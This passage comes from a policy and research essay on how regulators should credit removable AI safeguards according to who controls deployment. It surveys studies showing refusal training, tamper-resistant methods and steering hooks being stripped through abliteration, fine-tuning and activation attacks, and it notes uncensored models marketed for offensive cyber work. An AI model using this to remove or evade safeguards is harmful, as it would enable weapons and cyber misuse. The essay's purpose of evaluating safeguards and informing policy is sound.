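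Companies do have other reasons to pay, and Williams and colleagues mention customers' trust, a head start on future regulation and protection against reputational damage. These reasons are strongest for visible accidents, since a chatbot that encourages self-harm embarrasses its developer even when another company hosts it. They are weaker for small developers with little reputation to lose, so credit might make more difference to them.

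An assessor can rate the risks of accidents and deliberate misuse separately and let a removable safeguard lower only the accident rating, so that credit for the safeguard doesn't justify a dangerous release. The developer would also have to show that deployers run the safeguard. Kapoor and colleagues already recommend that developers disclose which safety practices they carry out themselves and which they leave to others, so that companies adopting a model can see what is missing.

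Credit on these terms would encourage developers to make safeguards easy to install as well as effective. In the guard model example, raising the share of conversations covered from 70% to 90% would cut the average rate of dangerous advice from 0.22% to 0.14%, without any improvement to the guard.

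## The case for credit that depends on who controls the deployment

A simple approach is to let a removable safeguard lower a model's accident rating but not its misuse rating. The more general view is that the credit an assessor gives a steering vector or guard model should depend on the deployment and the threat. The same vector might earn a lot of credit on a developer's API and almost none in a model whose weights users can download.

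Tse and colleagues set risk thresholds in a similar way. They recommend judging four factors together: where a model runs, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A change in deployment can alter the risk significantly even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

### A formula for credit

The position can be written as a sum over the sources of risk:

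C = Σ wᵢ pᵢ eᵢ

A source i might be ordinary people who host the model themselves, or a group trying to build a weapon. The weight wᵢ is the share of the total risk that comes from that source, pᵢ is the chance that the safeguard is still running when that source uses the model, and eᵢ is the fraction of the harm it then prevents. C is the fraction of the total risk that the safeguard removes. (In the earlier example about the EU's safety margin, p had the opposite meaning, the share of risky use without steering.)

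The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a safeguard prevents 80% of harm while it is on, 70% of ordinary self-hosters keep it on, and no determined misuser does. If 90% of the risk comes from deliberate misuse and 10% from accidents among ordinary users, the credit is

0.9 × 0 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

If the shares are the other way round, it is

0.1 × 0 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, or 50.4%.

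The two cases have the same safeguard and users but a different mix of risks. On the developer's API, nobody outside the company can switch the safeguard off, so p is close to 1 for everyone. Determined misusers will still try jailbreaks, so suppose the safeguard prevents only half of the harm they would otherwise do.

| Where the risk comes from | Credit for a public download | Credit on the developer's API |
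|---|---|---|
| 90% deliberate misuse, 10% accidents | 5.6% | 53% |
| 10% deliberate misuse, 90% accidents | 50.4% | 77% |

Many models are available in several places. For accidents, p is an average across those places, weighted by how much people use each one. A determined misuser will look for the place with the weakest safeguards, so for that person p is the lowest value available. Once a developer has published a model's weights, steering on its own API therefore does little to prevent misuse by anyone who can run the model themselves. It still has some effect on people who lack the hardware for a very large model, but only if every host they can reach also keeps the steering on.

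### Stolen weights

The API column holds only if the weights stay secret. A thief who copies them gets the model without the steering hook, just like someone who downloads open weights, so credit for a closed model depends on the company's security as well as the safeguard.

How much theft matters depends on who the misusers are. Zhang describes five tiers of attacker that the RAND Corporation defined for assessing the theft of model weights: amateurs; lone professionals with a few weeks and up to $10,000; criminal syndicates and insiders; and two levels of operation by leading cyber-capable institutions. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, which Zhang quotes, Google argued that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources. It thought they were unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at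 the level of syndicates and insiders.

If Google is right, p stays high for the people who most need the model's help. But the argument covers only theft by the misusers themselves. A more capable thief could publish or sell the weights, and p would then fall for everyone who obtained a copy. The argument is also weaker for cyberattacks, where a state agency might both want the model's capabilities and be able to steal the model.

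In the API example with 90% deliberate misuse, suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals and publishes the weights while the model is still useful. For determined misusers, p falls to 0.9, and the credit falls from 53% to 48.5%. If the deliberate risk comes entirely from a state agency with a 60% chance of stealing the weights, the credit falls to 26%.

Capabilities can also leave a closed model without anyone stealing its weights. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports a warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI that China-based AI companies are distilling American frontier models. A model trained on another's outputs runs without the original's steering hook. Steering still offers some protection, because the new model cannot learn directly from dangerous answers that the original never gave. But the new model may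 pick up general reasoning or coding skills that someone can later put to harmful use.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats each source's p as a separate number, but one group's actions can change another group's p. For example, ordinary users can download a copy from which a professional team has already removed the intervention.

Suppose 90% of unskilled misusers would run a model with its built-in safeguard if no stripped copy existed, but only 20% would if one were easy to find. If there is a 50% chance that such a copy appears, the average p is 55%, but the true value would be either 90% or 20%. Thousands of stripped models are already online, so an assessor should normally use the lower value.

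The value of e can also change after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a safety evaluation covers one model, not the versions other people make from it, and that the gap widens as they modify those versions further. A host might keep a developer's steering vector on a fine-tuned copy, where it works less well. Both p and e would then need new estimates, but the developer may not know the copy exists.

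A single average can also hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose accidents with a model cause 100 units of harm a year, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a deliberate attack that causes a million units. The expected harm from the attack is also 100 units a year, so each source has a weight of one half. With the earlier figures for a public download, the safeguard earns 28% credit, all of it for preventing accidents, while the attack remains as likely as before.

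An assessor can avoid this problem by calculating credit separately for each threat and requiring each one to meet its own limit. In the example, the safeguard would get 56% credit against accidents and none against the attack. Separate calculations also remove the need for wᵢ, which is probably the hardest of the three numbers to estimate.

Developers have published little that would help anyone estimate it. Zhang examined the safety frameworks of twelve developers, as of April 2026, for descriptions of who might misuse a model to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Magic, an AI company, imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe the attackers. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published no such descriptions, although they have the least control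 over who uses their models.

### Tiered release

Proposals for tiered release are similar to conditional credit because they base how people can access a model on the evidence that it is safe. Özcan and colleagues would keep most models open. For frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as the biomedical repositories dbGaP and UK Biobank restrict their data. They also suggest sandboxes where researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights.

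These two forms of access affect different parts of the formula. Vetting reduces the number of malicious people who get the model, so it lowers the risk itself, but a vetted researcher with the weights can still leave out the steering hook. If one vetted researcher leaks the weights, most of the benefit of vetting disappears too. In a sandbox, the operator controls the software and can keep p close to 1. A developer should therefore claim credit for vetting when it gives researchers the weights, and for steering when it gives them a sandbox.

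*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers, which regulators or other independent bodies would administer:

- **AI for Learning** would consist of deliberately limited models, which developers could publish openly and people could use anonymously.
- **AI for Exploration** would serve researchers and businesses, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises.
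- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** would be available only to vetted organisations, with full logging and no public download of the weights.

A model would fall into the highest tier indicated by its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, or its purpose and safety record. A developer therefore could not move a very capable model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. If tests had shown that a model's safeguards were removable, the model would get the narrowest access its tier allowed, or move up a tier until the developer supplied better evidence.

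MAIAM restricts the deployment when a safeguard is weak, whereas conditional credit takes the deployment as given and values the safeguard accordingly. The results are often the same. Under both, a dangerous model whose only protection is a steering hook would stay on a hosted service. But if a model's main risk is accidents, a removable guard could earn it substantial credit under conditional credit and would count against it under MAIAM.

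A staged release can provide some of the evidence for either approach. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access gradually so that developers can watch for risks and adjust their safeguards before publishing the weights. A trial on the developer's servers can help estimate e by showing how well steering works. It provides no direct evidence about p after release, because the people in the trial can't remove the steering.

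The credit also has to change when the deployment does. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in how they release a model. For example, Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. In that time it could have claimed credit for any safeguard running on its own service, but credit for preventing deliberate misuse should have ended the day the weights became public.

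### The FDA's rules for abuse-deterrent opioids

American drug regulators have already dealt with a safeguard that users try to defeat. Some people crush or dissolve opioid tablets to snort or inject the drug, so manufacturers have made tablets that resist crushing, turn to gel in solvents or release a substance that blocks the opioid's effects. The Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) explains what evidence a manufacturer needs before it can describe these properties on the label.

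The FDA divides the evidence into four categories. In the first, laboratory staff try to defeat the formulation, starting with household items such as spoons, coffee grinders and vinegar, and record how much effort it takes. Once they succeed, they don't have to try more sophisticated methods. The second category compares drug levels in people's bodies after they take intact and manipulated versions.

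For the third, experienced recreational users rate how much they like the drug in a randomised, double-blind trial. On one scale, 0 is strong dislike, 50 is neutral and 100 is strong liking. If someone's highest rating is c for an ordinary version of the drug and t for the manipulated deterrent version, the reduction is

(c − t) / (c − 50) × 100%.

Ratings of 90 and 70 would give a reduction of 50%. One of the FDA's suggested analyses tests whether more than half of participants reach a minimum reduction the manufacturer chose beforehand. This prevents a large effect on a few people from making the average look good.

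The fourth category is studies of actual use after the drug goes on sale. They examine whether the formulation has meaningfully reduced abuse, addiction, overdose and death. According to FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics*, companies selling brand-name opioids with these label claims must carry out such studies.

Each claim has to name the routes of abuse that the evidence covers. A tablet that resists extraction for injection might carry a claim about intravenous abuse, with a warning that people can still abuse it by mouth or by snorting. The FDA stresses that "abuse-deterrent does not mean abuse-proof". It may require a new label if people learn to defeat the formulation or switch to a more dangerous route. It may also refuse a claim if the product resists manipulation less well than an approved version of the same opioid.

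An assessor could treat AI safeguards in much the same way. Tampering tests correspond to the first category, which a steering hook in an open release would fail immediately. Evidence that hosts and users keep a safeguard on corresponds to the fourth. A developer might then claim that its steering vector reduces harmful health advice on named hosting services, while stating that it offers no protection against someone who downloads the weights.

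The history of OxyContin, a brand of the opioid oxycodone, shows why evidence from actual use matters. A version designed to deter abuse replaced the original in August 2010. Ten years later, the FDA asked its advisers whether four required studies and other research showed a meaningful reduction in abuse, misuse and overdose (agenda for FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee*, 2020). The agency's own analysis found less abuse by routes other than swallowing, but no robust evidence of a meaningful fall in overall abuse (Citeline, *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*). Most of the advisers reached a similar conclusion (The Hospitalist, 2020).

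A safeguard can therefore work as designed and still have little effect on total harm. The FDA acknowledges that current formulations do not effectively deter people from swallowing the tablets, one of the most common forms of abuse. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* describes mixed evidence from Canada, where reformulated OxyContin was associated with fewer overdose deaths involving that type of drug, but most opioid deaths did not involve snorting or injecting oral products. In the formula's terms, e was high for a source with a fairly small w.

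Some people also switched drugs. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* summarises a study by Cicero and colleagues, which found that among patients entering treatment for opioid dependence, the percentage using heroin rose after the new formulation appeared. If steering effectively prevents someone from misusing one model, they could likewise switch to another.

According to *Postmarketing Research for Opioid Abuse-Deterrent Formulations*, four opioid products have abuse-deterrent labelling, but none has earned the additional claim that requires the FDA's highest level of evidence, which comes from studies after approval. AI developers might find such evidence even harder to collect, because models change faster than drugs and nobody can survey all the private copies.

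The two cases also differ in other ways. Someone who defeats one tablet has to start again with the next, whereas someone who removes a model's safeguard can copy the result with almost no effort. The FDA can order changes to a drug's label, and the manufacturer can improve later batches, but neither remedy has an equivalent for weights that people have already downloaded. People who abuse an opioid mainly endanger themselves, so making abuse harder for some of them is worthwhile even if others succeed. With a biological weapon, one success could kill many people. The guidance also concerns what a label may claim, while credit for an AI safeguard can decide whether a developer releases the model at all. The precedent is therefore a good guide to testing and describing safeguards, but it gives no reason to credit a removable one against catastrophic misuse.

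### Whether conditional credit is too complex to enforce

Critics can object that regulators would never manage to estimate these numbers for every model, host and threat, and that developers would choose the estimates that suited them. A flat rule of no credit would be much easier to check.

In practice, an assessor would not need most of the numbers. Rating threats separately removes wᵢ, and for determined misuse of a public download p is effectively zero, so nobody has to measure e either. That leaves a short set of default rules, which a developer could depart from only with evidence:

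| Deployment | Credit against accidents | Credit against deliberate catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's API, weights kept private | The effect shown in tests | The effect shown under attack, reduced for the risk of theft |
| Sandbox or approved host, weights kept private | The effect shown in tests, if the operator keeps the safeguard on | The same as for the API, with theft from the operator included |
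| Download for vetted users | Only for use where evidence shows the safeguard is on | None for the safeguard; possibly some for the vetting |
| Public download | Only for use where evidence shows the safeguard is on | None |

The EU's Code already requires developers to consider their release strategy when they choose mitigations, so tying credit to who controls the deployment would make an existing duty more specific. The FDA runs a graded scheme without a fixed threshold for how large an effect must be. It considers all the evidence and compares each new product with those already on the market.

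Someone independent would still have to check the developers' claims. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* compares three ways to assign tiers, which could be used just as well to assign credit. Developers can assign the tiers themselves, which is quick but lacks outside verification. Legislators can set thresholds in law, which has more authority but is slow and crude. MAIAM recommends the third option, in which an independent body certifies each case against published evidence. Özcan and colleagues admit that controlled access needs continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure, and those costs would be hardest on small developers.

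The objection is most convincing for accidents in open releases, where p, the share of ordinary use with the safeguard on, matters and is hard to measure. Large hosts could report which safeguards they run, and attested hosting, in which a host proves what software it is using, might make those reports more reliable. Self-hosters report to nobody, so a cautious assessor would count their use as unprotected unless the developer had evidence otherwise. If hosts handled 60% of ordinary use and kept the safeguard on for 90% of it, p would be 0.54, and a safeguard that prevented 80% of harm would get about 43% credit against accidents.

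## How easily safeguards are removed, in tests and in use

Whether a safeguard is still running when someone uses a model depends partly on how hard it is to remove. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out an inference-time intervention with no effort. Researchers have measured how much effort it takes to undo three kinds of safeguard built into the weights: ordinary refusal training, safeguards hardened against tampering, and filtering training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

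### Refusal training and the safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous capability is hidden by refusal training. They tested five of Meta's Llama-3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion), each as released and again after removing its refusals.

One test measured compliance. The researchers put 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks to each model, and an automated grader judged whether it had complied. The other measured knowledge, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves but draw on related expertise. They took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to A, B, C and D, so a model that was inclined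 to refuse still gave a measurable answer. They then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the increase in this product when the safeguards are removed. On the biology questions, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, ranging from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards. Refusal training had changed whether the models would answer but left their knowledge intact.

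This explains why the gap widened with scale in both families. Suppose the smallest and largest Llama models each comply with 5% of requests before removal and 95% after. The smallest would then go from about 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest from 0.04 to 0.81. An assessor who tested only the released versions would think the two models were about equally safe.

The product is a rough measure. Random guessing on four options gives 25% accuracy, so a stripped model with no relevant knowledge would still score about 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that the measure is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP. They studied only two model families, both from 2024 and neither hardened against tampering. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about today's models, but presumably larger models will still contain more knowledge and refusal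 training will still leave it in place.

Developers cannot count on an attacker ending up with a worse model after removing its safeguards. When the researchers removed refusals by fine-tuning, answers to harmless trivia questions became 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although the loss was smaller in larger models. Abliteration, which edits the refusal direction out of the weights, left quality about the same.

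More recently, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight model, succeeding between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. They published the study with Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. The difference between the models also partly reflects how they are deployed, since Anthropic keeps Claude's weights and can run safeguards that outsiders cannot reach, but the result for GLM-5.3 doesn't depend on the comparison with Claude.

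### Safeguards hardened against retraining

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make trained-in safeguards survive further training. One of them, Representation Noising (RepNoise), trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

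Another method, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It rehearses attacks while the model is still in training. At each round the developer simulates some harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack does less damage. The objective, in the notation of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) slightly simplified, is to minimise

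L(θ) = average of H(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks

where θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after an attack, and H is a measure of harmfulness. The average covers only attacks that the developer chose to simulate. Casper and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of such methods, each of which trains against a narrow class of tampering.

TAR's developers claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the models the developers had released and mostly kinds of attack that the developers said the methods could resist. Small changes to the tests reversed many of the results.

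Chance partly explains why RepNoise and TAR looked more durable in their original tests than in later ones. The original RepNoise test always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. In two of three settings, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 after the same attack. TAR reduced its model's score on WMDP's biology questions to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Its developers reported that two attacks failed to raise this score and a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the three attacks, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

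The best run matters because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%.

Averages can hide the same problem. TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported the mean result in their main table. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on one fine-tuning method with one dataset. Suppose 27 attacks leave a model scoring 25% and one restores its score to 65%. The mean is 26.4%, which looks like near-perfect protection, even though anyone who finds the successful attack can recover the knowledge.

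Qi and colleagues also found that changing the wording around a question could change the result without retraining. An early version of the TAR model scored near chance in the standard format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its whole answer. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. TAR also reduced the model's general usefulness more than the original tests had suggested.

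These results suggest that the knowledge was hidden rather than erased, since fine-tuning on other material could not have restored erased knowledge. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its score after fine-tuning on material that its developers had chosen because it was safe for the model to keep.

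Qi and colleagues think hardening may still make attacks more difficult, and they would like developers to state precisely how difficult, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would specify the attacker's data, methods, computing power and number of attempts. An assessor could then give a hardened safeguard credit against attackers below its rating, but a separate steering hook in an open release would get no credit because an attacker could remove it immediately.

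However, fine-tuning may be the wrong attack to rate these safeguards by. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, evaluates tampering that involves no training. It tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its original training; and a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. One family of attacks worked through the text a model receives, and another worked through its internal representations. Safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning remained brittle, and harmful responses increased substantially.

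Only retraining the model triggers a self-destructive safeguard, so it does nothing against an attacker who leaves the weights unchanged. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that, on three sets of harmful requests, attacks that needed very little computing raised the success rate against hardened models from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. Some defences still blocked most requests in some tests, but the highest figure is about what Dombrowski and colleagues found for ordinary refusal training.

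*TamperBench* (2026), a University of Waterloo study, compared nine kinds of tampering and found that all 21 open-weight models it tested were vulnerable. Hardening methods applied after the main training mostly failed. The study also found signs that later training affects a model's resistance to tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama-3 and Qwen3. Developers therefore cannot safely assume that a defence tested on one model family will work as well on another.

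Policy papers have been slow to reflect this. In February 2026, more than a year after Qi and colleagues first published their results, Özcan and colleagues still cited TAR as a promising approach, though they called such methods early-stage and technically demanding. By August, Casper and colleagues were asking whether training applied to a finished model can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge at all. An assessor should not credit a hardened safeguard based on its developers' own tests, because the record so far suggests that it will perform much worse when outside testers vary the attack even slightly.

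### Knowledge the model never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They left the text unfiltered for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others.

Their filter had two stages, because examining every document closely would have taken too much computation. They first used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms were kept without further checks, which cleared more than 90% of the text with very little computation. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, examined the rest and kept the harmless documents. The whole process used less than 1%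 of the computation needed for training.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the main phase of training, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list caught, about 8% of the total. In a shorter final phase, they compared this approach with one that also used the classifier and dropped about half as many documents. Neither approach noticeably harmed the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

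Measuring what the models didn't know was also difficult. Someone who knows no biology can get 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format that never shows the model the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it.

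The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed. The models substantially resisted this attempt to restore the missing knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Another attack, altering the filtered models' internal activations, was surprisingly effective at raising their scores on the multiple-choice questions. It failed in the harder format, so the researchers suspect that it had taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice tests.

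Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or about $100 of computing if renting one processor costs $3 an hour. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study had at least a million dollars. The experiment therefore shows that filtering withstands a cheap attack that defeats the alternatives, but it does not show how well filtering would hold up against an attacker with that much money.

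A bigger limit is that the model can use information it receives while running. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed particular facts but left the ability to read and use a scientific passage, which also makes the models useful for ordinary biology.

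Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, made models resist answering even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is reassuring for single facts, but less so if the hard part is choosing among hundreds of papers, reconciling them and adapting a method to the equipment at hand. A capable model could do that for a person who would struggle to do it alone.

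The same property could be useful on a developer's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter a model's training data and then connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. The developer would be adding a dangerous capability at inference time instead of a safeguard. Anyone who stole or downloaded the weights would get the safer version, without the database.

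How far these results extend to the largest models is uncertain, because those models may be able to work out missing facts from what remains. Wallace and colleagues' inconclusive filtering result for gpt-oss does not settle this, because halving the data on a subject leaves far more to learn from than removing all of it. Filtering also suits some risks better than others. Text about enhancing viruses is a small and fairly distinct part of biology, but the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it. It is therefore hard to see what Z.ai could have filtered out of GLM-5.3 without making it a worse programmer.

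### Stripped models in circulation

Removing refusals has become routine outside the laboratory. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, reported that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. A report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026) in May put the number of abliterated models at more than 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. The two counts may not cover the same tags, so they are a poor measure of growth from May to July.

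Removing a model's safeguards now takes little skill. An investigation by the *Financial Times* and the safety research group Alice, as summarised by the law firm Akerman, showed that a free tool could strip the safeguards from models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and others in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. The stripped models responded to prompts about biological weapons and malware. The tool's creator reports that people have used it to make more than 3,500 variants, with 13 million downloads in total.

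Such figures don't measure misuse. One person can download a model many times, and automated systems download models too. The developer of a stripping tool told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely makes a model answer questions. Security professionals also have a legitimate use for models that will write attack code, because they test their own systems with them. Stripped models are also a small share of the total. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) covers 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, and 6,500 would be less than 0.4% of them. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary users, who mostly download other models, but it doesn't matter to someone looking for a stripped model, since one is enough.

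People have also abliterated the most capable open models. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October Hugging Face took down an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had marketed it for offensive cyber operations. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available in November, and the uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

Companies have begun to offer models with safeguards removed. Gizmodo reports that a startup called Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards the month after Z.ai released the original. The company advertises it for offensive cyber work and red teaming that other models refuse to do. Customers of such services need neither the skill to remove safeguards nor the hardware to run the model, which weakens the argument that the cost of running very large models keeps unskilled people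 from misusing them.

These counts record changes to weights, so they don't measure how many deployers keep the safeguards that a developer ships, which is the figure an assessor would need for p. A host that leaves out a steering hook or never loads a guard model has no altered file to upload, so it doesn't show up in any of them, including the count of stripped models on Hugging Face.

An assessor could better estimate how often safeguards are removed in use by sending the same test prompts to every large host of a model and comparing the answers with those from the developer's own service. Comparing downloads of a separate guard model with downloads of the model it protects would also give a rough idea of interest in the guard. Neither method would show whether people who run models privately keep the safeguards.

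### Safeguards lost by accident

Many people weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Qi and colleagues distinguish between the security problem of stopping any adversary and the safety problem of an average user who removes a safeguard without realising it. The safety problem can lead to the security problem, because malicious users can exploit a model that a company has accidentally weakened and then offered to the public.

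Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit contains 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, as well as sets of 50 and 1,000 training examples that they filtered to include only safe responses. A developer can fine-tune a model on the safe examples and check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

The hardened safeguards have held up poorly when models are fine-tuned on harmless data. Besides the RepNoise model that failed after 100 harmless examples, O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking rapidly lost its effect when they fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text. The choice of harmless data also matters. TAR's developers tested fine-tuning on economics texts and concluded that people could adapt the model while preserving the safeguard. When Qi and colleagues used permitted biology texts, which are much closer to the protected subject, the score recovered. A hospital or drug company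 would be more likely to fine-tune on texts like these.

The models with filtered training data were the exception. Fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text did not improve their knowledge of biological threats, because the text did not supply what was missing and the models had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

An inference-time intervention can be lost when a host changes its serving software and forgets to reinstall the hook, or when an enthusiast converts the weights to a compressed format for a laptop and shares the result without the guard model. The model still produces fluent answers, so people may not notice the loss. But if a company fine-tunes a model heavily and keeps its separate guard model, the removable safeguard may protect it better than the built-in one.

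Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal training, which matters when an assessor rates the risk of accidents. If most people will use fine-tuned copies of a model, tests of the released version overstate the protection from refusal training. The developer should repeat the tests after typical harmless fine-tuning and claim credit only for the protection that remains.

### Whether use restrictions travel with the model

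Most popular models have no licence that could require users to keep safeguards in place. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive open-source licences. Licences that meet the standard definition of open source cannot restrict what people use a model for. Another 17.8% have custom licences that include an acceptable-use policy, and 3.4% are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

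Licence restrictions on a model's use seldom carry over to applications built on it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traces more than 87,000 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application built on the model. Licences designed to prohibit uses such as surveillance were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. In the rest, someone reading the application's licence would not learn that the model came with limits on its use.

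The study counts labels, so it doesn't show that people broke the restrictions. A missing label also doesn't necessarily release anyone from them. The study covers applications, while many derivatives are models. But a condition to keep a steering hook installed would have to pass along the same chain, and a deployer who has never seen it is unlikely to meet it. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that rights holders who need compliance back up the licence with contracts or controlled access.

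### A difference in kind or only in cost

In cases of deliberate misuse, the tests support the parity argument. Inference-time interventions and trained-in refusals differ only in how much effort they take to remove, and the difference is small. Someone can strip a model's refusals in minutes on a laptop, or download a copy that somebody else has stripped.

Tampering tests that involve no training further weaken the distinction between steering and trained-in refusals. Someone running their own copy of a model can cancel a trained-in refusal by altering the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights. Steering acts at the same point in the computation. Whoever controls the serving software can therefore leave out steering and override trained-in refusals, so storing refusals in the weights does little to change who controls the safeguards.

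| Safeguard | What a downloader gets by default | Deliberate removal in tests | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | The model without it | Nothing to remove | A guard model is unchanged, if the deployer still runs it |
| Refusal training | The safeguard | Compliance with dangerous requests rose from under 5% to as much as 95% (Dombrowski and colleagues) | Can weaken |
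| Hardened safeguard | The safeguard | Attack success rose from under 10% to 16–97% without retraining (*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*) | RepNoise largely failed after 100 examples (Qi and colleagues) |
| Filtered training data | A model that lacks the knowledge | Substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, but could use text supplied at run time (O'Brien and colleagues) | Unchanged |

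Hiding a capability is different in kind from never creating it. Removing a model's refusals exposes knowledge the model already has, whereas someone attacking a model trained on filtered data has to supply the missing knowledge, and an attacker who already has it needs the model less. The difference is not absolute, because a rich attacker can buy data and training time, and a good model given a document can make better use of it than the attacker could.

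Neither steering nor ordinary refusal training should therefore count as a mitigation against catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. A hardened safeguard could count as a partial mitigation against attackers with a stated budget, once outsiders have tested it with attacks its developers did not choose.

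## How well steering and similar controls work while they are left on

A safeguard can prevent little harm even while it is running. In the earlier formula for credit, e is the fraction of harm it prevents during that time, and the examples assumed values such as 80%. Researchers have tested steering mostly on open-weight models, many of them small. Anthropic and Google have tested probes on Claude and Gemini, with better results.

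### Early results

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) was an early success for steering. It raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The method trains a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, then steers only the heads where the probes are most accurate.

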